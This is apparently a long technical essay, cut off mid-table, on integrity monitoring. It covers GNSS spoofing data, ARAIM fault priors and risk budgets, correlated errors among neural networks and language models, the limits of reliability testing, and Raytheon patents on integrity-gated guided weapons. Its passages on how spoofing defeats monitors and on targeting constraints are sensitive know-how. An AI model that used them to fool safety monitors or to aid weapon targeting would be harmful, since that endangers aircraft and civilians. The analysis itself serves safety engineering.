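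OPSGROUP estimates that spoofing affected about 300 flights a day in January 2024 and about 1,500 a day by August. In the month from 15 July, it affected 41,000 flights in total. These estimates come from the positions that aircraft broadcast, and the true numbers could be significantly higher. IATA (2026), the airlines' trade association, found that reported spoofing incidents rose by 193 per cent between 2023 and 2025, while reported jamming rose by 67 per cent.

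Crew reports depend on someone noticing and writing in, so automatic recordings are a useful check. IATA's *GNSS Radio Frequency Interference Safety Risk Assessment* (2026) draws on data from about 30.7 million flights between August 2021 and December 2025. The rate of GPS signal loss doubled from 28.1 per 1,000 flights in 2021 to 56.1 in 2024, then barely changed in 2025, when the provisional rate was 57.1. But these figures measure lost signals, and a spoofing attack can succeed without causing a loss. IATA notes that false positions sometimes appear without any cockpit warning.

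Interference remained common in late 2026. Noëth (2026), in *Dozens of aircraft affected by suspected GPS jamming over The Netherlands*, describes a disruption on 9 November. Katola (2026), in *GPS jamming hits northern Europe in two big November waves*, reports that a Finnair flight approaching Kuopio had to climb away after interference, but had a safe alternative and landed on time from another direction.

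The European Union Aviation Safety Agency (EASA) considers spoofing a greater safety risk than jamming because spoofing may not be obvious at once, as jamming usually is. EASA's bulletin *Global Navigation Satellite System Outage and Alterations*, issued in July 2026, states that crews have no specific cockpit alert to distinguish the two.

Much of the spoofing that affects airliners is crude. OPSGROUP lists false positions at airports in Beirut, Amman and Simferopol, sometimes far from the aircraft, and comparing them with the aircraft's last known position would expose many of them. As of 2024, OPSGROUP had no evidence that anyone was deliberately targeting civil aircraft. Military units aim the signals at drones and guided munitions, and passing airliners receive them too. Weapon designers therefore have to expect opponents who deliberately target the weapon with false signals.

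### What an opponent controls

RAIM already assumes the most harmful size and direction for a fault, so an opponent who chooses those values gains nothing.

RAIM's assumptions are much less pessimistic about how often faults occur and how many occur together. *Advanced RAIM* explains that service history alone could not guarantee low enough fault priors, even if faults were sure to continue at the same rate, so the operators' commitments are essential. The receiver calculates the probability of a combination of faults by multiplying their priors, as if the faults were independent. If both constellations had wide faults at once, the receiver would have no satellites left for a comparison, so it can only subtract the probability of that combination from its allowed risk.

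An opponent who transmits false signals decides when the fault occurs and how many signals it affects. The figure of 1 in 100 million for two simultaneous wide faults is then irrelevant, because one transmitter can cause both faults.

IATA counts 37.9 million flights in 2024, about 104,000 a day, so 1,500 spoofed flights a day is roughly 1 in 70. This is not the rate of hazardously misleading information, because many of the affected flights were presumably nowhere near landing and crews often noticed the spoofing. But if LPV-200 approaches were spoofed at that rate, other protections would have to catch all but about 1 case in 70,000 to keep the risk within the allowed 2 in 10 million.

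A measured rate of spoofing would be an unreliable prior because the rate depends on what people decide to do. It rose fivefold in the first eight months of 2024, and OPSGROUP reports that it fell significantly around the Black Sea after Ukraine destroyed a Russian spoofing platform on a disused oil rig. An average over all routes is also a poor guide to the rate on a flight towards a defended area, where a weapon is most likely to go.

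A safer choice is to set the prior to 1, which assumes that an attack is under way. In the two-constellation example, this raises the bound from 10.1 metres to 13.0 metres. The calculation still needs one constellation that the opponent has left alone. If the opponent may have falsified both, the receiver has no trustworthy position for comparison and the protection level is infinite. A designer can therefore allow for frequent attacks by widening the bound, but allowing for attacks on every signal requires adding a source of measurements that the opponent cannot reach.

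### Looking for a source the opponent cannot reach

Adding constellations helps against wide faults because their ground segments are separate. That separation doesn't protect against a transmitter near the aircraft, because the signals from all the constellations are weak and the receiver typically picks them up through the same antenna. OPSGROUP expects extra constellations and frequencies to give very short-term protection at best, until spoofers change their settings.

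Authentication makes satellite signals harder to imitate. According to an FAA presentation, the signals are easy to imitate because they follow open public standards, and most devices accept whatever they receive. An authenticated signal carries a cryptographic mark that only the satellite's operator can produce. However, the mark doesn't show how long the signal took to arrive. A genuine signal that someone records and rebroadcasts late can still carry a valid mark, even though the delay changes the measured distance. Authentication also doesn't provide another measurement. If a receiver rejects every false signal and cannot receive the real ones, it has no position, much as if someone had jammed it. This is better for integrity than using a false position, but it reduces availability.

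Inertial sensors come closer to independence because they measure acceleration and rotation inside the vehicle and do not need radio signals. However, their small errors accumulate. Belfer Center's *Navigating Without GPS* (2026) describes position errors that grow with the square or cube of time. A constant acceleration error of 0.01 metres per second squared, about a thousandth of gravity, amounts to 18 metres after a minute and 1.8 kilometres after ten minutes. Inertial sensors can therefore expose a sudden jump in position, but they are much less useful against a false position that drifts slowly. Many aircraft also use GPS to correct their inertial systems, so false signals can corrupt those systems too. OPSGROUP lists these hybrid systems among those that spoofing disrupts.

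Cameras, terrain maps and magnetic measurements fail for other reasons. The Belfer Center points out that matching camera images to stored scenes fails under cloud, and that matching the shape of the ground works poorly over flat land. In its software demonstrator, which does not simulate spoofing, typical errors are about 6 metres for image matching, 28 metres for terrain matching and 95 metres for magnetic navigation. A satellite spoofer would not directly affect the last two, but they would be far too coarse to support a bound of 35 metres.

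Independent sources help only if the monitor compares them. *A Safety Cage for Reliable GNSS and AI-based PNT* (Gomez, Griggio and colleagues, 2026) combines a satellite receiver with a camera system in a simulated car. One rule blocks the satellite position if its protection level exceeds a limit based on the width of the road. Another gives the position less weight if the protection level suddenly rises. A full set of consistent false signals would probably keep the protection level low and steady, so these two rules would let the false position through. The camera system measures only relative movement, so on its own it would be better at catching a jump than a slow drift.

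EASA advises crews to check their position against navigation aids that do not use satellites, and to check satellite time against other clocks. IATA adds visual references and a call to air traffic control. A weapon far from its operators has few of these checks. If its monitor uses the same signals as its guidance, spoofing will mislead both.

### Many images, one mistake

A weapon's camera that records 30 images a second provides limited redundancy, because successive images show the same object in nearly the same light from nearly the same angle, and the same neural network interprets all of them. If an unusual paint scheme makes a bus look like a missile launcher in one frame, it will probably do so in the next. A designer can add redundancy by running several networks on each image, but they all still receive the same image.

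Runs of errors matter when software tracks an object over time. *Explaining Unreliable Perception in Automated Driving* (2025) considers a car that is approaching a stopped vehicle and whose software loses track of it after nine consecutive missed detections. If the detector misses 10 per cent of frames and the misses are independent, the chance that it misses nine particular frames in a row is one in a billion. If instead 1 vehicle in 100 has an appearance that the detector misses 95 per cent of the time, and the overall miss rate is still 10 per cent, the chance is about 1 in 160, or six million times higher. Testers who looked only at the overall rate would see no difference.

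*Driving Video Retrieval for Complex Queries with Structured Grounding* (2026) measured a milder version of the effect in a system that searches driving videos. The system scored 73.2 per cent with all its detections and still scored 70.2 per cent after a random half were deleted. Deleting one continuous block of each object's detections lowered the score to between 62.6 and 67.5 per cent, depending on the block's length.

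Networks that have learned from similar data are not independent either. In *Hidden Clones*, Bugaud (2026) tested 17 models that answer questions about images. The models came from eight families, and those within a family had related designs and training. Across about 20,000 questions, the correlation between two models' results averaged 0.67 within a family and 0.53 between families. A correlation of 0 means no linear relationship, and 1 means that the two models succeeded and failed on the same questions.

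The effect on a group of models is simple to calculate. If n errors have the same standard deviation σ, and every pair has correlation ρ, the variance of their average is σ²(1 + (n − 1)ρ)/n. For independent errors it would be σ²/n. The group is therefore worth only

n_eff = n / (1 + (n − 1)ρ)

independent measurements. For 17 models with a correlation of 0.53, this gives 17/9.48, or about 1.8. As n grows, n_eff approaches 1/ρ, so no number of such models can ever be worth two independent ones. *Agreement Overstates Evidence* (2026) derives the same kind of ceiling for groups of language models that act as judges.

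Work on language models suggests that the pattern extends beyond images. *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026) found an average correlation of 0.77 between the forecasting errors of models from three companies, and cites typical values of 0.1 to 0.3 for human forecasters. *Shared Item-Level Error Limits the Aggregation of Small Language Models* (2026) asked models to estimate quantities and found error correlations of about 0.91 between repeated answers from the same model and 0.59 between different models.

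| Correlation between errors | Worth of 5 sources | Worth of 17 sources | Limit for any number |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 (independent) | 5 | 17 | None |
| 0.2 (human forecasters) | 2.8 | 4.0 | 5 |
| 0.53 (image models from different families) | 1.6 | 1.8 | 1.9 |
| 0.77 (forecasting models from three companies) | 1.2 | 1.3 | 1.3 |

Bugaud's own estimate for the 17 image models is somewhat higher, at 2.86 independent voters, because it measures how the variation is spread across the whole group instead of the variance of an average. By either measure, the 17 models provide less redundancy than three independent models would.

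Each model's error can be split into a part common to all the models, with variance ρσ², and a part of its own, with variance (1 − ρ)σ². Comparing the models reveals only the second part. The common part moves every answer in the same way and leaves no residual, like Gδ in the satellite equation.

Suppose a weapon may engage only if two networks both identify a military target, and each network misidentifies 1 in 100 civilian vehicles as one. If their errors were independent, both would be wrong about 1 in 10,000 civilian vehicles. With a correlation of 0.53, both would be wrong about roughly 1 in 187, so the second network would reduce the risk by less than half. The correlation might well differ for military sensors or at lower error rates, but a designer would have to measure it before claiming any benefit from the second network.

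Nagao and Machida (2026) point out in *Reliability Characterization for N-version Object Detection* that no voting rule can recover from an error that all the detectors share. In Bugaud's test, all 17 models failed on 1.1 per cent of the questions. On another 2.5 per cent, the best model was right but the majority was wrong. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) reports that models which failed a multiple-choice question picked the same wrong option 87 per cent of the time on average. Some of that agreement is chance, since such questions offer few options, but a majority vote of 15 models still scored 84.3 per cent, below the best single model's 90.5 per cent.

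Sensors that rely on different physics, such as a camera and a radar, should share fewer causes of error than two networks that process the same image. But a camera and a radar may both have trouble with a half-hidden vehicle, and an opponent can build a decoy to deceive both.

The ARAIM treatment of wide faults suggests how a designer could account for errors that agree. The designer would assign a prior probability to the hypothesis that all the image networks are wrong together, and the weapon would need a separate source that remains reliable when they are. If that probability were 1.1 per cent, as in Bugaud's test, and the allowed risk were 2 in 10 million, as for a landing approach, the separate source could be wrong in no more than about 1 in 55,000 of the cases where all the networks are wrong.

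## Integrity risk: dividing an allowed failure rate and proving it

Every protection level starts from an allowed risk, such as 2 in 10 million for an LPV-200 approach. In aviation, that figure depends on the harm a failure could do. *Advanced RAIM*, the Stanford chapter, gives a five-step scale. A catastrophic failure may cause a crash. A hazardous one may seriously injure or kill some passengers, or badly overload the crew. A major failure causes discomfort or a much heavier workload, a minor one forces a change of route, and a failure at the lowest step has no effect on safety. For large aircraft, regulators normally tolerate a catastrophic failure about once in a billion flight hours, a hazardous one once in 10 million and a major one once in 100,000.

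The severity of a misleading position depends on what the aircraft is doing. On an ocean crossing it counts as major, but on an approach with vertical guidance it counts as hazardous, because the ground is close. The EU-U.S. Working Group C ARAIM Technical Subgroup's *Milestone 2 Report* (2015) gives this as a main difference between ordinary RAIM and the vertical form of ARAIM. The same receiver therefore needs much stronger evidence for the approach than for the ocean crossing, even when the error is the same.

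The Stanford chapter takes the figure of 2 in 10 million per approach from standards for an older system, in which ground stations check the satellites and broadcast corrections. Those standards partly reflected what the older system could achieve, so the figure doesn't follow purely from aviation's scale, and some doubt remains about how the standards apply to ARAIM. A weapon programme would have no such precedent, and it couldn't use aviation's scale to determine what rate of wrong engagements is tolerable in war.

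Martini, Rippl and Meurer's *Integrity Support Message Architecture Design for Advanced Receiver Autonomous Integrity Monitoring* lists further limits for the same approach, stricter than the alert limit. Without a fault, the error must stay within 4 metres 95 per cent of the time and within 10 metres in all but 1 case in 10 million. With a fault, it may exceed 15 metres in only 1 case in 100,000. These limits are needed because a monitor that guards only the 35-metre vertical limit could leave large errors below it undetected, according to the ARAIM technical subgroup's description of the reference algorithm.

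### Dividing the total

Engineers divide the total with a tree. At the top is the allowed risk, and below it are the fault-free case, independent satellite faults and faults that affect a whole constellation. Each fault branch ends in a product, which Martini and colleagues write as

P(misleading) = P(fault occurs) × P(monitor misses it) × P(it causes an unsafe error)

Suppose 20 satellites are in view and each has a 1 in 100,000 chance of being faulty. The chance that one of them is faulty is about 2 in 10,000. If every fault made the position unsafe and the receiver had no monitor, the risk would be a thousand times too high. The monitor can miss at most 1 in 1,000 dangerous faults, and fewer if the other branches are to have a share of the allowed risk. To meet the limit without a monitor, each satellite could be faulty at most 1 time in 100 million.

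The 2022 algorithm by Blanch and colleagues allows a risk of 8 in a billion for each of the 25 occasions during an approach when the position could be misleading. A receiver that can exclude any one of 20 satellites or either of two constellations has 23 possible positions to choose from, counting the one that uses every satellite. Dividing the risk equally among them gives each a share of about 3.5 in 10 billion. The receiver must set the shares before it processes the measurements, because otherwise it could give the largest share to whichever position it selects.

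It must also subtract from the allowed risk the probability of the fault combinations that it does not monitor. The algorithm starts with all combinations, whose probabilities add up to 1, and moves them one at a time onto the monitored list until the total probability of the rest is a small enough part of the allowed risk. This procedure does not depend on satellites, so a designer could apply it to any list of faults with known probabilities. A 2003 proposal for guided munitions used its own fault tree.

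### A second budget for false alerts

The continuity requirement for LPV-200 allows an 8-in-a-million chance of interruption, from all causes, in any 15 seconds. The Stanford chapter describes a design that allocates half of this, 4 in a million, to the receiver's own tests. A 150-second approach contains ten such intervals, so the full allowance is about one interrupted approach in 12,500. The integrity requirement allows one misleading position without an alert in 5 million approaches, so the allowed rate of interruptions is 400 times higher.

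The false-alert allowance fixes the detection threshold, which is then used to calculate the protection level. The five-instrument example shows how strongly the allowance affects the protection level by varying it while holding the integrity risk at 1 in 10 million and the fault prior at 1 in 100,000.

| Allowed probability of a false alert | Threshold | Protection level |
|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 0.83 s | 2.44 s |
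| 1 in 100,000 | 1.06 s | 2.61 s |
| 4 in 1 million | 1.10 s | 2.65 s |
| 1 in 10 million | 1.25 s | 2.80 s |

Cutting false alerts by a factor of 10,000 raises the protection level by only 15 per cent. The first row would be 2.38 s, but ordinary noise sets a floor of 2.44 s at any threshold. A real receiver would need slightly higher thresholds because it tests itself more than once in 15 seconds.

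With both budgets fixed, the designer can't trade missed faults against false alerts during the flight. Worse measurements make the system unavailable instead. This would be useful for a weapon, because a commander annoyed by repeated halts could not quietly raise the threshold without also increasing the bound.

Alerts for real faults also interrupt the approach. The ARAIM TSG says these take up just a fraction of the continuity requirement at typical fault rates, but this holds only while faults are rare.

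### Estimating a fault prior

Counting faults requires an agreed definition of a fault. *Determination of Fault Probabilities for ARAIM* (Walter, Blanch and colleagues, 2019) defines a satellite as being in a fault state when its ranging error, at the worst-placed user, exceeds a set multiple of the error figure that it broadcasts. Under this fixed rule, any two observers with the same data get the same count. Walter and colleagues also considered a statistical definition, in which a fault is an error that does not fit the nominal distribution, but applying it would often require looking at the surrounding data.

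The quantity that a receiver needs is the probability that a fault is present now. This depends on how often faults begin and how long they last:

fault prior = fault rate × mean time to notify

The mean time to notify is the average time from the start of a fault until the operator corrects it or warns users. The GPS operator commits to no more than 1 fault in 100,000 hours for each satellite. Multiplying that rate by a mean time to notify of one hour gives a prior probability of a fault of 1 in 100,000.

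To estimate a rate from a few events, Walter and colleagues assume that faults follow a Poisson distribution, as events do when they occur independently and at a constant average rate. If k faults occur in a total observation time T, their estimate is

R = (k + ½) / T

The extra half comes from a standard way of expressing initial ignorance about the rate, and it keeps the estimate above zero even when no faults have been recorded. They also recommend adding one fault to the count, so that a single new event does not immediately invalidate the published figure.

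For faults that affect a whole constellation, evidence accumulates slowly because there is only one constellation to watch. Showing a rate of 1 in 10,000 per hour takes about seven months with no faults, or 1.7 years with the extra fault added. A rate of 1 in 100,000 takes about six years, or 17 with the extra fault. Rates for single-satellite faults take less time to show, since 30 satellites supply 30 satellite-hours every hour. Walter and colleagues found five GPS faults in 11 years. That averages about 2 in a million per satellite-hour, but they took the rate from the worst three-year stretch, which was 5.7 in a million. They still used the operator's committed rate of 10 in a million, because they advise against ever using a lower one.

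The assumptions fail for GLONASS. It averaged 36.6 single-satellite faults a year, but the yearly count went from 2 in 2015 to 31, 16 and 7 in the next three years, and some satellites that had faulted soon did so again. Walter and colleagues concluded that the Poisson method did not really apply and declined to validate the operator's draft figure. GLONASS had only two constellation-wide faults in nine years, but because each lasted about ten hours, the chance that one was under way at a given moment was about 3 in 10,000.

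An assumption needs more evidence when a failure would be more severe. Walter and colleagues accept a prior of zero for GPS constellation faults in horizontal navigation, where a misleading position is a major failure, but use 1 in 10,000 for vertical guidance, where it is hazardous. For horizontal navigation, regulators allow an argument from similarity, and ordinary RAIM had assumed a zero prior for over 20 years. No new constellation fault had occurred in the meantime, but a good service record was not enough by itself for vertical guidance.

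### Recent GPS and Galileo records

Stein, Finn and colleagues (2025), in *An Analysis of Global Positioning System Standard Positioning Service Performance for 2024*, count a fault when a satellite's error exceeds 4.42 times its broadcast bound. They look for faults in two ways. They compare each satellite's broadcast orbit and clock, at five-minute intervals, with precise values that analysts calculate afterwards. They also check distances measured by ground stations every 30 seconds. Either method can produce false alarms, so they examine each suspected fault by hand.

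| Signals | Healthy satellite-hours | Faults | Rate per hour | Share of time in a fault |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| L1 (basic civil signal) | 270,313 | 1 | 3.7 in 1 million | 2.1 in 1 million |
| L1 with L2C | 209,271 | 4 | 19.1 in 1 million | 11.4 in 1 million |
| L1 with L5 | 148,158 | 2 | 13.5 in 1 million | 3.2 in 1 million |

The commitment in each of the last two columns is 10 in a million. The basic signal met it, but the L1 and L2C pair missed it twice. The L1 and L5 pair, which vertical ARAIM needs, would have missed the rate, although L5 was still pre-operational. No fault affected more than one satellite.

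Four faults are too few to prove that the true rate has risen. At a true rate of exactly 10 in a million, a year with 209,271 satellite-hours would produce four or more faults about once in six years. It is more worrying that two of the four occurred on the same satellite, SVN 71, on 1 and 3 November. Walter and colleagues had supported their independence assumption by noting that no GPS satellite had faulted twice in 11 years, but SVN 71 now has.

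Galileo has a shorter history. In *Galileo Broadcast Ephemeris and Clock Errors and Observed Fault Probabilities for ARAIM*, Alonso Alonso found two satellite faults between August 2017 and July 2022. If about 20 satellites were healthy at a time, that period covers roughly 880,000 satellite-hours, and the formula gives a fault rate of about 3 in a million per hour. The European GNSS Service Centre's *Galileo OS SDD*, which defines the open service, now includes minimum performance levels for single-satellite and constellation faults. Coordinates' *GNSS Constellation Specific Monthly Analysis Summary* (2025) describes clock errors that degraded several Galileo satellites in May 2025. Analysts would have to find the cause before deciding whether to count this as several single-satellite faults or one constellation fault.

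Organizations other than the operators monitor the satellites. The FAA's *2023 Q2 ARAIM Report* tracks the fault parameters with GPS data from 2008 and Galileo data from 2020, and the agency's *Galileo Open Service Performance Analysis Report* (2025) covers Galileo's general performance. GMV's *Integrity and Continuity Analysis for GPS* (2026), produced for Britain's aviation regulator, checks GPS each quarter against international requirements, using data recorded in Nottingham. Because the signals are public, anyone with a good receiver can detect a satellite error, and the operator cannot hide it.

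### Why testing alone cannot show the rate

The records support a prior fault probability of about 1 in 100,000. The remaining factor of about 1,000 comes from analysis of the monitor. Testing the whole system and counting its failures would take too many tests to be practical, though it would be simpler.

If a system fails with probability p in each of n independent trials, the chance of seeing no failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. Setting this equal to 5 per cent gives the largest p that a clean record leaves plausible:

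p ≈ 3/n

Showing with 95 per cent confidence that a failure rate is no higher than 1 in 10 million takes about 30 million trials without a failure, or about 47 million if one failure occurs. The approach requirement of 2 in 10 million would take 15 million approaches without a failure, or 71 years of continuous approaches at 150 seconds each. Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock made the same calculation for driverless cars in their 2016 RAND report *Driving to Safety*. Showing that the cars match the death rate of American drivers would take 275 million miles without a fatal accident.

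Ricky Butler and George Finelli of NASA gave the classic statement of the problem in their 1993 paper, *The Infeasibility of Quantifying the Reliability of Life-Critical Real-Time Software*. Confirming a rate of one failure per billion hours, the usual figure for catastrophic failures, would take 3 billion hours without a failure, or about 340,000 years on one computer. They showed that two alternatives also take too much testing. The first is to extrapolate from the falling failure rate as engineers fix bugs, which takes too long to reach such low rates. The second is to run several separately written programs and take a vote. Calculating the failure rate then depends on the programs failing independently, and confirming that at the required level would take just as much testing. John Knight and Nancy Leveson had tested independence in 1986, with 27 programs written separately to one specification.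 In a million test cases, the programs failed together much more often than they would have if their failures were independent.

Bev Littlewood and Lorenzo Strigini reached a similar conclusion by Bayesian reasoning in the same year, in *Validation of Ultrahigh Dependability for Software-Based Systems*. If an assessor starts with no strong opinion about a program and then watches it run for a time t without failing, the chance that it will run for another t without failing is only about one half. After a thousand hours without failure, a claim about a billion hours must therefore rest almost entirely on what the assessor believed beforehand.

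Littlewood and John Rushby looked for a way round this in a 2012 paper on systems with two channels, one complicated and the other so simple that it might contain no faults. The chance that both fail is at most the failure probability of the complicated channel multiplied by the probability that the simple one is imperfect. If the complicated channel fails once in 1,000 uses and engineers are 99.9 per cent sure that the simple one has no faults, the product is 1 in a million. Both of those starting figures are achievable, but one misunderstanding could make both too optimistic. In a weapon, a clock or a map boundary could plausibly serve as the simple channel, but a target recogniser could not, because software can only be called perfect against a complete specification, and nobody has one for what a tank looks like.

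Other researchers get more information from each test. Shuo Feng and colleagues reported in *Nature* in 2023 that concentrating simulated traffic on dangerous encounters sped up the evaluation of driverless cars by a factor of 1,000 to 100,000. To convert the results back into a real accident rate, they have to know how often such encounters happen on the road. Traffic data can supply that frequency, but in war the opponent decides how often the difficult cases come up.

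The navigation method is consistent with Butler and Finelli because nobody measures a rate of 1 in 10 million directly. The receiver also avoids assuming that faults and missed detections are independent, since it calculates the chance of missing a fault given that the fault is present and has the most harmful size. But engineers still have to know how healthy measurements behave far out in the tails, where events are also rare. Martini and colleagues estimate that collecting 100 million samples at one per second takes at least three years. Errors persist from one second to the next, and if only samples a minute apart count as independent, the time grows to more than ten years. Engineers accept this gap in the data because they understand the physical causes of the errors and can add a margin with overbounding. They understand much less about what causes a neural network's errors.

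### What happens when faults are common

A fault prior of 1 in 100,000 is extremely low for recognition software. Nobody has measured a true fault prior for learned vision, but 1 in 100 is a reasonable figure for an illustration, close to the share of questions on which all of Bugaud's image models failed together. With N independent measurements, each faulty with probability p, the chance that exactly f are faulty is

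P(f) = [N! / (f!(N − f)!)] · pᶠ · (1 − p)ᴺ⁻ᶠ

For the five instruments, the two priors give very different results.

| Faulty instruments | Prior of 1 in 100,000 | Prior of 1 in 100 |
|---|---|---|
| One | 5 in 100,000 | 4.8 in 100 |
| Two | 1 in 1 billion | 9.7 in 10,000 |
| Three | 1 in 100 trillion | 9.8 in 1 million |
| Four | Negligible | 5 in 100 million |

The allowed risk is 1 in 10 million. Double faults account for 1 per cent of it with the lower prior, but with the higher prior they are almost 10,000 times as likely as the allowed risk, and triple faults are about 100 times as likely.

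If a designer kept the single-fault assumption, the calculation would not reveal the problem. The earlier calculation, with only the prior changed, gives a protection level of 3.44 s, which looks reasonable. But if two instruments are wrong by the most damaging amount, about 7 s in the same direction, the error exceeds 3.44 s without an alert roughly 2 per cent of the time. Double faults occur about once in 1,000 tests, so the real risk could be 2 in 100,000, or 200 times the figure the bound relies on.

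The calculation also has to cover double and triple faults. The receiver then compares the average of all five instruments with the average of every group of four, three and two, which makes 25 comparisons. Subtracting the chance of four or more faults leaves about half the allowed risk. Solving the protection level equation with that remainder gives about 4.6 s, nearly twice the 2.53 s found with the lower prior. The bound is finite only because this example has one unknown, which any two healthy instruments can determine. A satellite receiver with five satellites and two faults has three healthy distances for four unknowns, so its protection level is infinite.

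The effect on continuity is far larger. At any moment there is a 4.9 per cent chance that at least one instrument is faulty, and a large fault will correctly set off an alert, so about one use in 20 is interrupted. Adjusting the threshold cannot prevent these interruptions, because the faults are real.

The system would have to identify faulty instruments, remove them and carry on. In the worst case the faulty readings agree with one another, so the healthy instruments must be in the majority. If each instrument has a prior fault probability of 1 in 100,000, three are enough, because two of them fail together only 3 times in 10 billion. If the prior is 1 in 100, nine are needed, because five lose their healthy majority about 1 time in 100,000 and seven about 3 times in 10 million, both too often. The instruments must also be independent, and Bugaud's image models were far from independent.

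Reducing each source's fault rate therefore lowers the integrity risk more than adding sources does. At a fault rate of 1 in 1,000, five independent instruments would be enough, since three of them would fail together about once in 100 million.

### The records a weapon programme would need

Accident reports alone can't give the prior probability of a fault, because they count failures but not the opportunities for failure. GPS analysts also log the hours when satellites work properly, so they can divide the number of faults by total satellite-hours. Both quantities have counterparts for a weapon that recognises targets.

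| Element | GPS record | Counterpart for target recognition |
|---|---|---|
| Definition of a fault | Ranging error above 4.42 times the broadcast bound | A stated class that contradicts an independent identification of the object |
| Exposure | Healthy satellite-hours | Every object that the software assessed, including those nobody attacked |
| Duration | Minutes until users receive a warning | Time from the start of a flaw until every unit with it stops or gets a correction |
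| Common cause | Satellites affected by the same event | Software version, training data and sensor type |
| Conditions | Satellite health and operating mode | Weather, range, viewing angle, camouflage and decoys |

The programme would have to log faults that the halt trigger caught as well as those it missed. Otherwise a good monitor would make the recogniser look more reliable than it is, and the designers might then relax the monitor.

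Fault duration is hard to apply to software. When a satellite clock fails, operators usually notice within hours, but a flaw in a trained network is present in every copy from release until somebody finds it. Multiplying a low fault rate by an hour would therefore badly understate the probability that a flaw is present. Such a flaw is more like the GLONASS constellation faults, which were rare but long and affected most of the satellites at once.

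If a programme applied Walter and colleagues' formula to encounters instead of hours, and added the one extra fault they recommend, it could support a prior of 1 in 100 with 150 verified encounters and no faults. A prior of 1 in 1,000 would take 1,500 encounters, and 1 in 100,000 would take 150,000. A few hundred frames of one bus count as one encounter. A programme could collect this many encounters by running the software on surveillance flights with no weapon attached and having people later establish what each object was, preferably from sources other than the same images.

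Each new software version or new theatre of war weakens the case for counting old encounters. Walter and colleagues used only the 11 years in which GPS had operated consistently enough for the data to be treated as one record. Designers who retrained a recogniser every three months would have to collect its 1,500 encounters in that time or show that the update left the relevant faults unchanged. Encounters with decoys need a separate count, and even that would cover only the decoys that opponents had tried so far.

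## Alert limits, and a guided weapon that checks its own aim

The size of an alert limit depends on what an aircraft could hit if its position were wrong. Over the Atlantic that is another aircraft many kilometres away, while a few hundred feet above a runway it may be a church tower. A better receiver lowers the protection level but doesn't change the alert limit, because the obstacles are the same.

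ICAO sets the alert limits for civil aviation in Annex 10 to its founding convention, and member states copy them into their own rules. For example, *Amendment to Philippine Civil Aviation Regulations* (Civil Aviation Authority of the Philippines, 2023) reproduces the table of limits and some of the reasoning behind it.

| Operation | Horizontal alert limit | Vertical alert limit | Main danger |
|---|---|---|---|
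| Ocean crossing | 7.4 km | None | Traffic on a neighbouring route |
| Flight near an airport | 1.85 km | None | Other traffic and high ground |
| Non-precision approach | 556 m | None | Drifting sideways towards obstacles |
| Approach with basic vertical guidance | 40 m | 50 m | Descending into obstacles below the path |
| Approach to 200 feet, loosest limit | 40 m | 35 m | The same obstacles, with less height to spare |
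| Approach to 200 feet, strictest limit | 40 m | 10 m | A larger error than older landing equipment would let through |

Annex 10 gives reasons only for the 35-metre and 10-metre limits. The other dangers in the table follow from how pilots fly each operation. On a non-precision approach, for example, satellites guide the aircraft only sideways, and the pilot reads height from a barometric altimeter, which works by air pressure. The satellite position therefore needs no vertical limit.

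Approaches down to 250 feet have a vertical alert limit of 50 metres, according to Blanch and colleagues. A crew whose receiver shows a vertical protection level of 45 metres can fly such an approach, but not one down to 200 feet.

The 10-metre limit comes from the instrument landing system (ILS), which guides aircraft down with radio beams from the ground. Engineers worked out how large an error the ILS monitors could let through at 200 feet, and chose a limit that would keep satellite errors no larger. For the 35-metre limit, they assumed that the satellite height was wrong by 35 metres throughout the final approach, and checked whether the aircraft would still clear every obstacle. It would, but this result depends on the barometric altimeter, which a satellite fault does not affect. The pilot uses the altimeter to tell when the aircraft has reached the height for deciding whether to land.

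An approach that clears the obstacles can still end in an unsafe landing. In limited trials, errors below 15 metres consistently led to acceptable touchdowns. With larger errors, the crew could reach the decision height too close to the runway and try to land with an unusually high rate of descent. The annex relies mainly on the pilot to notice and correct this once the runway is in view, and it calls for a safety analysis before any system uses a limit above 10 metres. If no operator is watching a weapon, nobody can make that late correction, so its alert limit would also have to cover the last few seconds.

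The alert limits are also partly a matter of convention. Apart from the ocean and 35-metre limits, every alert limit in the table is about 2.5 times the accuracy requirement for the same operation, which 95 per cent of errors must stay within. On an approach, for instance, the horizontal alert limit is 40 metres and the accuracy requirement is 16 metres. With basic guidance, the vertical alert limit is 50 metres and the requirement is 20 metres. If vertical errors followed a normal distribution and only just met the accuracy requirement, they would exceed the alert limit about once in a million times. That is roughly five times the allowed 2 in 10 million, so even without faults a system has to be somewhat better than its accuracy requirement.

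### The Raytheon patents

On 23 May 2003 three inventors at Raytheon, an American arms manufacturer, filed two patent applications that brought integrity bounds and alert limits to guided bombs and missiles. Raytheon had also built the FAA's network of ground stations for checking GPS, which probably explains the vocabulary. *Method for providing integrity bounding of weapons* (McKendree, Britigan and Habereder, 2004) explains how to calculate a bound for a weapon and use it to choose between weapons. The second application describes a weapon that checks itself in flight and led to three patents, according to Patent Leaderboard's *John D. Britigan*. The last, Raytheon's *Munition with integrity gated go/no-go decision*, dates from 2008.

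The inventors point out that circular error probable puts no limit on how far the less accurate half of a weapon's shots may stray. They define weapon accuracy as "a calculated confidence that an intended engagement will occur" and weapon integrity as "a calculated confidence that an unintended engagement cannot occur."

A weapon, like a receiver, can do well on accuracy and badly on integrity, or the reverse. The inventors therefore argue that the decision to go ahead should often depend on integrity rather than accuracy.

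McKendree and colleagues' integrity bound resembles a protection level. It is a distance from the aim-point, and the integrity level is the probability that the weapon lands within that distance. A weapon with a bound of 50 metres and an integrity level of 0.999 lands more than 50 metres from the aim-point at most once in 1,000 shots on average. They calculate the bound beforehand from tests, simulations and models, whereas a navigation receiver recalculates its protection level as satellites rise and set. Checks in flight then establish whether the particular weapon is working well enough for the bound to apply.

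### An alert limit measured from a hospital

To set the alert limit, planners measure the distance from the aim-point to the nearest site they want to protect and subtract the reach of the weapon's effects:

alert limit = distance to protected site − reach of the weapon's effects

If a hospital stands 150 metres from the aim-point and the blast could damage it from 90 metres away, the weapon can miss by up to 60 metres before it endangers the hospital. This damage radius depends on the protected site as well as the warhead, because a bunker survives a blast that would destroy an open vehicle. McKendree and colleagues also include uncertainty about the radius, since a warhead may detonate at the wrong height or scatter its submunitions too widely.

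The planners then choose a weapon whose integrity bound is no larger than the alert limit. Raytheon gives a short list of bounds for one hypothetical weapon. The last column below applies these bounds to a warhead with a reach of 90 metres.

| Integrity level | Allowed rate of strays | Integrity bound | Closest permitted hospital |
|---|---|---|---|
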